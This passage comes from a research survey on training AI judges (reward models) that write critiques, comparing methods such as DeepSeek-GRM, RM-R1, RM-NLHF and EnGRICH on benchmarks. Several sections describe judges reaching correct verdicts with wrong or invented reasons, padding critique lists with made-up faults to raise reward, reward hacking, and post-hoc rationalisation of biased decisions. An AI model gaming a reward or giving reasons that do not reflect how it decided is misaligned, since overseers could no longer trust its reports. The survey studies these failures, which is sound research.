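Zhang and colleagues had run into this problem when they collected critiques for GenRM to imitate. They could keep only the critiques with correct verdicts, but many of these were still poor, because a bad critique has an even chance of ending in the right "Yes" or "No". So they gave the model that wrote the critiques a correct reference solution, which made real errors easier to find. Outcome-only training rewards correct verdicts whatever the reasons, without a reference solution to help, and a judge's reasons can get worse even as its verdicts improve.

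### DeepSeek-GRM

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built one of the first general-purpose judges trained this way. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge, DeepSeek-GRM, and its training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning. The judge can read any number of answers at once. It writes principles for the prompt, critiques the answers using those principles, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. For the cat question, the principles might be "names the right concept" and "explains it clearly".

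The idea came from a trial with existing models. Google's Gemma-2-27B was 59.1% accurate on RewardBench's hard chat subset without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct scores raised its accuracy to 68.0%. For GPT-4o, self-written principles made almost no difference (75.9%, against 76.1% without them), but filtered ones raised accuracy to 77.8%. Filtering requires the correct labels, so a judge couldn't do it on new answers, but the results suggested that a judge could gain from learning to write better principles.

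Training begins with rejective fine-tuning. Gemma-2-27B writes several sets of principles, critiques and scores for each prompt, and Liu and colleagues discard every output that doesn't give the labelled best answer the highest score. They also drop prompts on which all the outputs were correct, because these are too easy. The model rarely succeeds on some prompts, so they also collect outputs for which they tell it the best answer in advance. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. They then train the model to reproduce the remaining outputs.

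Liu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. An output received a reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best, and -1 otherwise. They gave no reward for correct formatting and relied on a stronger KL penalty to preserve it.

Each part of the method helped. The full system averaged 69.9 over four sets of test pairs, compared with 68.8 without reinforcement learning, 68.7 without rejective fine-tuning and 67.5 without principles.

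The trained judge can score the same new answers many times, in shuffled order, and add up each answer's scores. The judge writes new principles in each run, so the total reflects more criteria than a single score would. The scale also becomes finer, since 32 runs give totals between 32 and 320, and two answers that both get a 7 in one run will rarely have the same total.

Some runs go badly wrong, so Liu and colleagues trained a "meta reward model" to find them. It reads the principles and critiques from a run and estimates how likely the scores are to match the label. The system then adds up the scores from only the half of the runs with the highest estimates. Suppose four runs score the correct answer, about the cat, and the wrong answer, about entanglement, at 8-5, 7-6, 4-9 and 6-8. Over all four runs, the wrong answer wins by 28 to 25. If the meta reward model keeps only the first two,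 the correct answer wins by 15 to 11. The meta reward model is a scalar model, so an unexplained score determines which critiques count.

| Number of runs | Voting alone | With meta reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain from voting comes from the first eight runs. The starting score of 67.9 is somewhat low because the outputs were sampled with some randomness. A single run that always chooses the most probable next word gets the 69.9 mentioned above. Compared with that score, 32 votes add 1.1 points, and the meta reward model adds another 1.8. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one run of a 671-billion-parameter version.

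Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model from Gemma-2-27B, using the same data where possible. It averaged 68.6, only 1.3 points below a single run of DeepSeek-GRM, but the two models had very different strengths.

| Accuracy (%) | Scalar | DeepSeek-GRM, one run | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with meta reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
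| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, checkable correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one set of pairs labelled by human preference and another in which a program can check which answer is right. The scalar model scored higher on both, even when the reasoning judge was run 32 times. The result on the checkable pairs is surprising, because writing out the reasoning should help most there.

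### Longer reasoning and less data

Four later judges keep the reward for correct verdicts but change other parts of the method. They are RRM, J1, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026).

| Judge | Examples of reasoning it learned from first | Preference pairs | Answers read at once | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | 8,700, from o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | under 100,000 | two | 91.4 | 79.1 |
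| RRM, 32B | none added, but its starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1 | 420,000 | two | 91.2 | – |
| J1, 70B | none | 22,000, all synthetic | two, or one in a variant | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Think-J, 32B | 707, from DeepSeek-R1 | 9,800 | two | 90.5 | 79.8 |

The judges differ in size and starting model, so the table doesn't rank the methods. Comparisons within each project reveal more.

RM-R1 classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning before it compares the answers. For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and justifies the weights. For maths and code, it solves the problem and checks both answers against its solution. Chen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to a model that scored 85.8% on RewardBench. The score rose to 89.5% with reinforcement learning alone, 90.1% after adding rubrics, 90.8% after adding prompt classification, and 91.4% after adding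 examples of reasoning from stronger models. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, although it accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

A version fine-tuned on the same data to give the verdict with no reasoning scored only 0.5 points below RM-R1 on RewardBench, but 3.7 points below it on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. The reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because only RM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning.

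*Reward Reasoning Model* reports that its 32-billion-parameter model, RRM, scored 91.2% on RewardBench, against 90.4% for a judge trained on the same data to answer immediately. RRM scored 7.4 points higher on reasoning and 4.0 points lower on hard chat.

Chen and colleagues chose an example to show RM-R1's strengths, but it also shows how hard it is to check a judge's reasons. A user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained with reinforcement learning alone preferred a plain list, which it called clear and comprehensive. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight, criticised the list for including symptoms it described as atypical, such as vision loss, and correctly picked the other answer. But vision loss is a recognised complication of the disease, because the misshapen cells can block blood vessels in the eye. In training, RM-R1's verdict would have earned the full reward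 even though it rested partly on this doubtful reason.

J1 trains a judge without human labels. For each of 17,000 everyday prompts, a language model wrote a slightly different prompt and answered that instead, and this plausible answer to the wrong question served as the worse answer. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was a solution with the wrong result. Whitehouse and colleagues could then treat every verdict as right or wrong, even on matters of taste. The method assumes that a judge trained to spot these deliberately created flaws will also spot flaws that occur naturally. On PPE's human preferences, the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 66.3%, barely above the 65.9% of the model it started from. On checkable correctness, it improved from 65.7% to 72.9%.

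J1 also shows that judges that compare two answers can change their verdict when the answers swap places. On PPE's checkable pairs, the 8-billion-parameter J1 was right 59.2% of the time in one order and 58.4% in the other, but right in both orders on only 39.1% of pairs. Its verdict flipped on 36.8% of pairs. Rewarding the model only when it was right in both orders reduced the flips to 28.7%.

The variant of J1 that reads one answer at a time can't have this problem. It gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. No dataset contains the right scores, so in training the judge scores the two answers in a pair separately, and both outputs are rewarded if the better answer scored higher. At 8B, this judge ordered 53.8% of the pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. At 70B, its advantage over the judge that compares answers was smaller, with 65.0% correct against 61.2%, and both scored 60.0% on JudgeBench.

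Huang and colleagues studied how little training data a judge needs. They started with 10,000 preference pairs and kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. After removing similar prompts and checking accuracy, they had 707 pairs, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 68.8% to 76.5%. Telling the model to reason before its verdict, without fine-tuning it, lowered its accuracy to 58.8%.

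Training then continues with reinforcement learning. In one version, the judge also earns reward for correctly rating, on a scale of 1 to 3, how much better the winner is. Huang and colleagues kept this scale short because the judge's scores tended to move to the extremes during training.

In the other version, a critic receives a verdict and writes reasons for it. The critic is given the verdict the judge did not reach, and DPO trains the judge to prefer whichever output has the correct verdict. This requires a critic that can argue for either side, so a fluent critique is weak evidence that its verdict is correct.

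Huang and colleagues used their own data to retrain CLoud and the method of Ye and colleagues, which allows a direct comparison with these reward models that score after a critique.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| CLoud | 80.6 | 77.3 |
| Method of Ye and colleagues | 82.2 | 75.6 |
| Think-J | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Neither of the older designs beat the scalar model. Think-J beat it by a wide margin with Qwen as the base model, but with Llama the two were nearly level overall, and the scalar model scored 14 points higher on reasoning. The comparison is tilted slightly towards Think-J, because Huang and colleagues report whichever of its two versions did better.

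These projects had different results on how much reasoning a judge needs. RM-R1 and RRM became more accurate when allowed to write more, and RM-R1 was still improving at 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). J1's critiques settled at around 500 tokens, and Huang and colleagues found that longer reasoning didn't necessarily make Think-J more accurate. Longer reasoning also takes more compute. Even at 500 tokens each, RRM's 32 judgments for a group of eight answers come to 16,000 tokens, while a scalar model needs only eight passes for the same group.

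### Writing reasons for known verdicts

All the judges above learn from labelled pairs. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) wanted to use unlabelled pairs as well. They first trained a separate model to read a pair and its label and write a rationale for the label. Explaining a given label is easier than judging, so about 40,500 examples with rationales were enough. The model then wrote rationales for a million labelled pairs, and they trained a judge on these to write a rationale followed by a verdict.

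To avoid stock phrases, Wang and colleagues sampled several rationales for each pair and kept the one with the highest value of

-log p(rationale | pair, label) / log p(rationale)

Suppose a rationale that discusses entanglement has a log probability of -60 given the cat question and -120 on its own, for a score of -0.5. The rationale "This answer is clearer and more helpful" might have log probabilities of -45 and -50, for a score of -0.9. The specific rationale gets the higher score because it becomes much more likely when the model sees the pair.

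For unlabelled pairs, the judge supplied the verdict by majority vote over several runs, and the researchers discarded low-confidence verdicts. The explaining model added a rationale, and the researchers retrained the judge on the enlarged dataset. They did this three times, with 500,000 new pairs each time. The resulting judge, built on Llama-3.1-8B, beat an ordinary scalar reward model by 10.1 points on RM-Bench and a plain generative judge by 6.9.

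A confident mistake can still pass these filters, and then the explaining model writes a rationale for the wrong verdict. The researchers also check each rationale's length and structure, but not whether it is true.

### From benchmarks to training a policy

Most of these results are accuracies on fixed pairs. *Reward Reasoning Model* also trains a 7-billion-parameter policy, using the Elo ratings described above as the reward, on questions for which the training run had no answers. The policy's accuracy on two separate exams with known answers, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, rose steadily during training. These exams are an independent check on the reward, but only for questions with a right answer. The experiment did not include a scalar reward model for comparison.

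In another test, three judges labelled preference pairs for training a policy with DPO. The policy scored 55.4 on Arena-Hard with labels from the 32-billion-parameter RRM, 53.8 with labels from the 7-billion-parameter RRM and 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o, though the margins of error overlap.

Researchers have done less work on judges for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) notes that earlier methods gave each step only a number, which is open to reward hacking and gives the agent no written guidance on what to fix.

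Researchers at DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Google DeepMind worked on judges described here, but publishing a judge does not show that a company trains its products with it. Liu and colleagues listed using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning as future work. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI did train its Kimi K2 model partly on the model's own judgments of its answers.

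## Training a judge to give the right reasons

A reward for correct verdicts does not depend on the reasons given, so RM-R1's doubtful point about vision loss would not have lowered its reward in training. Several groups have since tried to grade the reasons too, mostly by comparing them with explanations that human experts wrote for the same pairs of answers.

### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips. The ads had to say that playing your game in advance relieves stress, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A never named the product, used hashtags and included some ads that were too long, and that answer B left out the idea of playing in advance.

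OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, so a test that counts only verdicts would mark both correct. But o3 made three of the experts' four points: it checked the length of the ads, spotted the missing name and noted that B dropped "in advance". o3-mini made none of the four. It praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which promised ads under 100 characters, but didn't check whether the ads kept to that limit.

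Rationale consistency measures this difference as the share of human experts' reasons for a verdict that a judge also gives. Wang, Liu and colleagues compute it in three steps.

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' explanation into separate points, drops vague ones such as "B is better" and merges duplicates.
2. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. In tests, every judge has to list the same number of reasons, such as five, so a long list brings no advantage.
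3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each human point from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully matched).

Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, which stops a single broad complaint from matching several. If pair k has H_k human points, and S_k is the highest total score that any such matching can reach, then over N pairs

rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ S_k / H_k

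For one pair, the experts made three points against a story, including that it confusingly named two characters Hinata. The critique from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was only that the story "has a Hinata dragon". This partial match earned 0.25, and the model missed the other two points, so it scored 0.25/3, or about 0.08, for the pair.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on 1,000 pairs, with an average of 4.4 human points each. The best models scored about 0.4. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Using a different model to match the lists hardly changed the scores. The researchers don't report how many of one expert's points a second expert would recover, so it is hard to know how bad 0.4 is.

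They call this problem "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well in training because it is pursuing some other goal. Here it means only that a judge gives the right verdicts for the wrong reasons, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the judge intends to deceive.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at Alibaba, measured how often judges reach a correct verdict with a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judges' critiques with human ones. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. The figure for Gemini may be too low, because it was grading its own critiques. In mathematics, the same models almost never reached a right answer through invalid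 reasoning. Lucky guesses are much rarer there because a maths problem has far more than two possible answers.

### How verdict-only training changes the reasons

Training a judge on verdicts alone makes its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one judge this way and another on both verdicts and reasons, then compared each with the model before training.

| | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
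|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general pairs | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Reasons about style alone | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |

The two judges earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts throughout training, but the one trained on verdicts alone increasingly made statements such as "Response B is more detailed". Checking whether an ad has more than 100 characters takes effort and rarely changes the verdict, so rewarding only verdicts does little to reinforce this check.

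Part of the measured fall in consistency comes from the way the researchers built the human lists. They told GPT-5 to keep only points about problems and errors, so praise can hardly ever match. In one pair of answers listing a video game character's moves, the weaker answer lacked a section on "Unique Abilities". Before training, the judge wrote that one answer had this section and the other omitted it, which counted as a match. After training on verdicts alone, it wrote that the better answer included all the required sections, and named this one. That counted as a miss, even though it implies much the same thing.

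But the shares of praise and evidence in the table don't depend on this matching. Wang, Wang and colleagues also saw a similar drift in a different judge. Its critiques used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs after training on verdicts alone, compared with 4,436 when the training also rewarded good critiques. The version trained on verdicts alone used words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging" more often, and words like "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable" less often.

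### Rewarding the reasons and the verdict

To train the reasons, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two scores:

reward = average precision of the reasons × correctness of the verdict

Correctness is 1 or 0. Average precision, a measure from search engine evaluation, gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. At each position k where the judge's reason matches a human point, the program computes the share of the first k reasons that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human points.

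Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of matches is 1/1 at position 1 and 2/3 at position 3, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67)/4 = 0.42. The judge's reward is 0.42 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the same two matches had been at positions 4 and 5, the reward for a right verdict would have been only 0.16.

The researchers trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with GRPO, using the experts' explanations in the public dataset HelpSteer3. Only the reward differed between the runs.

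| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | verdicts only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | verdicts and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | verdicts only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | verdicts and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The larger judge improved most on RM-Bench's chat category, from 68.7% to 74.9% accuracy, and on JudgeBench's coding questions, from 76.2% to 95.2%. Its accuracy in mathematics hardly changed on either benchmark.

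They then used each 30-billion-parameter judge to train a policy for 90 steps and tested the policies on the second version of Arena-Hard, which scores creative writing separately.

| Arena-Hard v2 score | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained with the judge of verdicts and reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

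The difference in creative writing is well outside the margins of error, but on hard prompts the margins overlap. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the gain in creative writing to hidden constraints in the prompts, such as word limits, and argue that a judge trained on verdicts alone is easier to game. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. They score each policy only once, at the end of training, so they don't show whether the judge's reward and the policy's true quality diverged during it. The policy got better, but that could simply be because the judge was more accurate.

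When the reward multiplied the two scores, the judge's verdict contradicted its own reasons in only 0.9% of cases. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, this rose to 7.8%, since the reward didn't depend on the verdict. They also tried adding the two scores, with a weight of 0.8 on the reasons and 0.2 on the verdict, so perfect reasons with a wrong verdict earned 0.8, while a right verdict with no matching reasons earned 0.2. Adding made the judge slightly more accurate than multiplying, with an average of 85.5% over the two benchmarks compared with 84.6%, but its verdict contradicted its reasons in 16.5% of cases.

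Multiplying also has a drawback, because a right verdict gets zero reward, the same as a wrong one, when its reasons match none of the experts' points.

The average precision score also doesn't penalize unmatched reasons at the end of the list. Suppose there are four human points, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. Adding six more reasons after the third would not lower the reward, and if only the last of them matched, the reward would rise from 0.42 to 0.50. The number of reasons is capped in testing but not in training, so a judge could learn to pad its list with faults, including invented ones.

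The language model that matches the lists can make mistakes too. In one published example, the experts objected that a command switched off every kind of import in a program when the user wanted to stop only one. The trained judge's criticism was that the answer didn't mention that the user might have to adjust imports by hand, and the matching model counted this as the same point. A judge trained against such a model could learn to write criticisms that are wrongly counted as matches. The researchers did, however, use a different model, DeepSeek-R1, to measure consistency after training.

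### Making human critiques go further

Because human critiques are scarce, Wang, Wang and colleagues designed their method, RM-NLHF, to spread a small supply of them over a larger dataset.

The first experiment tested ways to grade a critique automatically, using 49 critiques that people had marked as sound or flawed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the critiques directly, it agreed with the human marks 73% of the time, while the cheaper GPT-5 mini agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 92% for Gemini and 86% for GPT-5 mini when they compared the critique's main arguments with those of a human critique of the same pair. The sample is small, but the gaps are large, so models that can't reliably tell whether a critique is sound can still tell whether it resembles a sound one.

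RM-NLHF therefore rewards the judge when its critique is similar to a human's. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from both critiques and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's arguments that appear in the human critique with the share of the human's arguments that the judge covers. A wrong verdict earns 0. A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5. Unlike the product, this rule always rewards a right verdict. The F1 score also drops when the judge adds arguments that the human didn't make. The researchers report that rewarding coverage alone tended to cause reward hacking.

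For pairs without a human critique, a second model called MetaRM predicts the bonus. MetaRM is a scalar reward model that reads the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique. It learns from the pairs that do have human critiques, and it keeps learning throughout training because the judge's critiques change. Without these updates, its predictions slowly became less accurate.

Applying the bonus only to pairs with human critiques, and rewarding only the verdict on the rest, worked worse than ignoring the human critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting reward signals.

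The bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks, raising its average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8%, but that average leaves out one of the benchmarks.) The effect on a policy looked larger. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, judge models preferred the answers of the policy trained with RM-NLHF 52% of the time and those of a policy trained with a verdict-only judge 39% of the time; the rest were ties. The lead ranged from about 5 points with Qwen3-Max as the judge to 23 with Gemini 3 Pro. The policy trained with RM-NLHF wrote shorter answers, so a preference for length doesn't explain its lead.

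*R-Align* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and a second model approves its reasons after comparing them with a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. If the second model rejects two critiques, both earn 0, even if one covers most of the expert's points and the other covers none.

*EnGRICH* keeps more of the detail in the human critiques. It trains one model to write a rubric for each pair, listing the key points that a good critique should cover, and another to label each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score for the critique is

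2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the rubric has four key points. A critique that matches two, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving out the point it got wrong would have raised the score to 0.67, so a judge scores higher by omitting a point than by misstating it. As in RM-NLHF, this score is a bonus on top of the reward for a right verdict. The formula covers only the rubric's points, so it doesn't penalize a judge for inventing a fault outside the rubric.

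EnGRICH also uses the labels when every critique in a group reaches the wrong verdict, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. It picks one of the failed critiques, shows the judge which points that critique missed or got wrong, and asks for another attempt. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the old one in training. EnGRICH doesn't tell the judge that the first verdict was wrong, but the request for another attempt is a hint, and with only two possible verdicts, the judge can get the right one just by switching.

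The rubric writer learns from 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without. For the pairs without critiques, its reward depends on whether its rubrics score critiques that reach the right verdict above those that reach the wrong one. The only new information these pairs provide about good reasons therefore comes from verdicts, the kind of evidence the method was meant to improve on.

*EnGRICH* also provides an outside test of the two Alibaba methods. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

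| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Neither of the earlier methods clearly beat verdict-only training. The comparison is unfair to rationale consistency, which needs human reasons and so had only 12,000 training pairs, while the others had 60,000. But RM-NLHF had all 60,000, and its gains still nearly disappeared. Policies trained with the Gemma judges showed the same pattern. On creative writing in Arena-Hard v2, they scored 19.2 with the verdict-only judge, 18.9 with rationale consistency, 19.7 with RM-NLHF and 21.4 with EnGRICH.

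The developers of a competing method ran the test, and they may have tuned the other methods less carefully. EnGRICH also used a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, to build the first rubrics from the human critiques and to label examples for the second model. Some of EnGRICH's lead may therefore come from Qwen3.7-Max's knowledge rather than the experts'.

Its ablations, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, show how easily a reward for reasons can fail. The Gemma judge averaged 67.4% with verdict-only training. It averaged 66.7% when the researchers stopped training the rubric writer after its initial training on human critiques, and 67.4% when they graded reasons only on the pairs with human critiques. The second result agrees with RM-NLHF's finding that rewarding reasons on only part of the data doesn't help.

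Reasons can also be checked in mathematics, because a claimed error in a proof is either there or not. A verifier can correctly call a proof wrong while describing an error that doesn't exist. DeepSeekMath-V2, as Wang, Liu and colleagues describe it, uses a "meta-verifier" to penalise such invented errors. The average precision score and EnGRICH's rubric can miss them. This check is harder to apply to a poem or a message of sympathy, where people may disagree about whether something is a fault. Methods that use no human critiques, such as ReflectRM and ConsistRM, also lack the expert reference that made grading much more reliable in RM-NLHF's small test.

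### Do the written reasons lead to the verdict?

All of this work on human critiques assumes that a judge that gives the experts' reasons will also reach their verdicts. But a judge could pick a winner on some other basis and then write reasons that experts would approve of. This is post-hoc rationalisation, and Wang, Liu and colleagues themselves warn that judges' written reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of producing it.

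Their own experiments contain some evidence of this. The two judges earned almost the same reward for verdicts in training while their reasons diverged widely, so on those pairs a judge could find the right winner without giving the experts' reasons. The large rise in one-sided praise also suggests, as Wang, Liu and colleagues point out, that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. The judge trained on the weighted sum is the clearest case. It was the most accurate, yet about one in six of its lists contradicted its verdict, so the reasons on those lists can't have produced the verdicts.

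The product nearly eliminates such contradictions, but this doesn't show that the judge's reasons led to its verdict, because a judge that decides first and then writes matching reasons would look equally consistent. These judges also reason at length before they write the list, and the matching covers only the list. A judge might pick a winner during that earlier reasoning, perhaps because one answer is longer, and then list the faults that experts tend to mention.

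Better accuracy after training on reasons is also weak evidence that a judge's written reasons influence its verdicts, because the training could improve accuracy in other ways. When all eight verdicts in a GRPO group are right, a verdict-only reward gives the judge nothing to learn from, but a reward for reasons still separates better critiques from worse ones, so the judge learns from more of its data. Human explanations also contain information that labels don't, such as the fact that the length of an ad matters. A judge could learn this and give better verdicts even if the reasons it lists have no influence on them.

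A direct test would be to change the reasons and check whether the verdict changes. In the Schrödinger's cat example, researchers could replace "the answer names the wrong concept" with "the answer is clear and concise", and let the judge continue to its verdict. If the judge still rejected the entanglement answer every time, its verdict wouldn't depend on the written reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues didn't try this. The closest result is from MM-RLHF, whose reward model became more accurate when it was given human rationales in place of its own critiques. The score there clearly depended on the text, but a separate head trained to read critiques produced it, whereas a generative judge writes its own verdict.

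Whether the judge's reasons caused its verdict may not matter much for training a policy, because the policy's reward comes from the verdict alone. Better reasons help the policy only if they come with better verdicts. The cause matters more to a person who reads the critique to learn why an answer lost. A list of reasons that matches the experts' could hide a judge's preference for longer answers just as well as a vague list, and would be more convincing.

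A judge's reasons can also be useful whether or not they led to its verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise answers using only critiques, either from their judge, RM-NLHF, or from a judge trained only on verdicts. The revised answers solved 87.2% of the programming problems in HumanEval+ with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the other judge's. On a set of maths problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

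## When critiques improve accuracy and when they do not

The accuracy gain from critiques varies a lot between experiments. CLoud clearly beat a scalar model in its own paper, but its lead shrank when Yu and colleagues retrained it and disappeared when Huang and colleagues retrained it on smaller models.

A critique could raise a reward model's accuracy in four ways. It could carry knowledge from a stronger model that wrote it. Writing it gives the reward model more computation before it produces a score. It could help the reward model learn more from a small number of labels. Or the content of the critique could lead to a better score. The gain should vanish under different conditions for each explanation, so each needs its own control.

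### Separating the explanations

If a stronger model writes the critiques, the reward model may only be copying that model's judgments. Researchers can test this by training a scalar model on the stronger model's preferences without critiques, which Ye and colleagues did not do, or by having the reward model write its own critiques. Critic-RM learned from its own critiques and still beat a scalar model by 4.1 points, so copying a stronger model can't explain every gain.

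In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to reason before giving a verdict, then gave them rubrics from two sources. Each rubric is a short checklist of yes/no questions with an explanation of why they matter. The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubrics | Rubrics from a 32B model |
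|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 55.0 | 52.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 75.6 | 78.4 |

Tulu3-8B gained 15.4 points from the larger model's rubrics and lost 2.2 with its own. Qwen3-8B, which was already a better judge, gained only 3.7 points from the larger model's rubrics.

Researchers can test the effect of computation by giving a judge that writes no reasoning the same amount of computation in another form. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models can answer directly or "think", which means they write free-form reasoning before the answer. The table shows the 4B model's average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories.

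| Qwen3-4B as judge | Accuracy (%) | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| No thinking, three runs combined | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| No thinking, seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| No thinking, rubric in the prompt | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| No thinking, reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Combining three runs took more computation than thinking and added less than a point, so the amount of computation doesn't explain the gain from thinking. The form of the computation may explain it, since each step in a chain of reasoning can build on the last, while repeated runs are independent. Jayarao and colleagues didn't include a stricter control in which the judge writes text of the same length that is unrelated to the answers.

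If critiques mainly make up for scarce labels, their advantage should shrink as labels become plentiful. Ye and colleagues saw this when Command R+ wrote the critiques, which had lost most of their advantage by 200,000 pairs.

Changing only the text of a critique tests whether its content affects accuracy. In MM-RLHF, replacing the model's critiques with human rationales raised accuracy, although those rationales could reveal the human verdict. Kawabata and Sugawara ran a similar test with good and bad rubrics.

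### Thinking helps weak judges most

Thinking added about ten points on average at all three model sizes that Jayarao and colleagues tested. For the 4B model, accuracy rose from 60% to 79% on hard chat and from 77% to 96% on reasoning. Thinking also raised the average score on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, from 75.57 to 84.45.

The judge was also more consistent with thinking. The 4B model gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 91% of pairs with thinking and 83% without. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad out the worse answers, the judge's consistency was 83% with thinking and 74% without.

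Safety was an exception. A rubric written for the task raised the 1.7B model's accuracy on safety from 72% to 84%, while thinking left it unchanged. At 4B, accuracy was 95% with the rubric and 88% with thinking. A safety policy includes distinctions that a model can't work out by reasoning for longer, such as when a refusal goes too far. The 0.6B model stayed below 50% on both safety and hard chat even with thinking, and the safety rubric made it worse.

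Since the largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters, the experiment can't show whether stronger judges benefit as much. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested larger judges on questions about images. Annotators compared each pair of answers on several criteria separately, and the judge has to do the same. In one pair, both answers retold a comic panel for a blind reader. Annotators preferred one for its visual detail and the other for its accuracy, because the more detailed answer had invented the colours of the characters' shirts.

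| Accuracy (%) | Open-ended, no thinking | Open-ended, thinking | Reasoning, no thinking | Reasoning, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

Thinking improved both small judges and did little for the large ones. InternVL3.5 gives the cleaner comparison because the same weights run in both modes, while Qwen3-VL comes in two separately trained versions. The reasoning half has only 425 judgments, so the 32B model's 2.5-point gain there amounts to about ten verdicts. The 8B Qwen model with thinking came within a point of the 32B version without thinking, which suggests that thinking partly substitutes for size.

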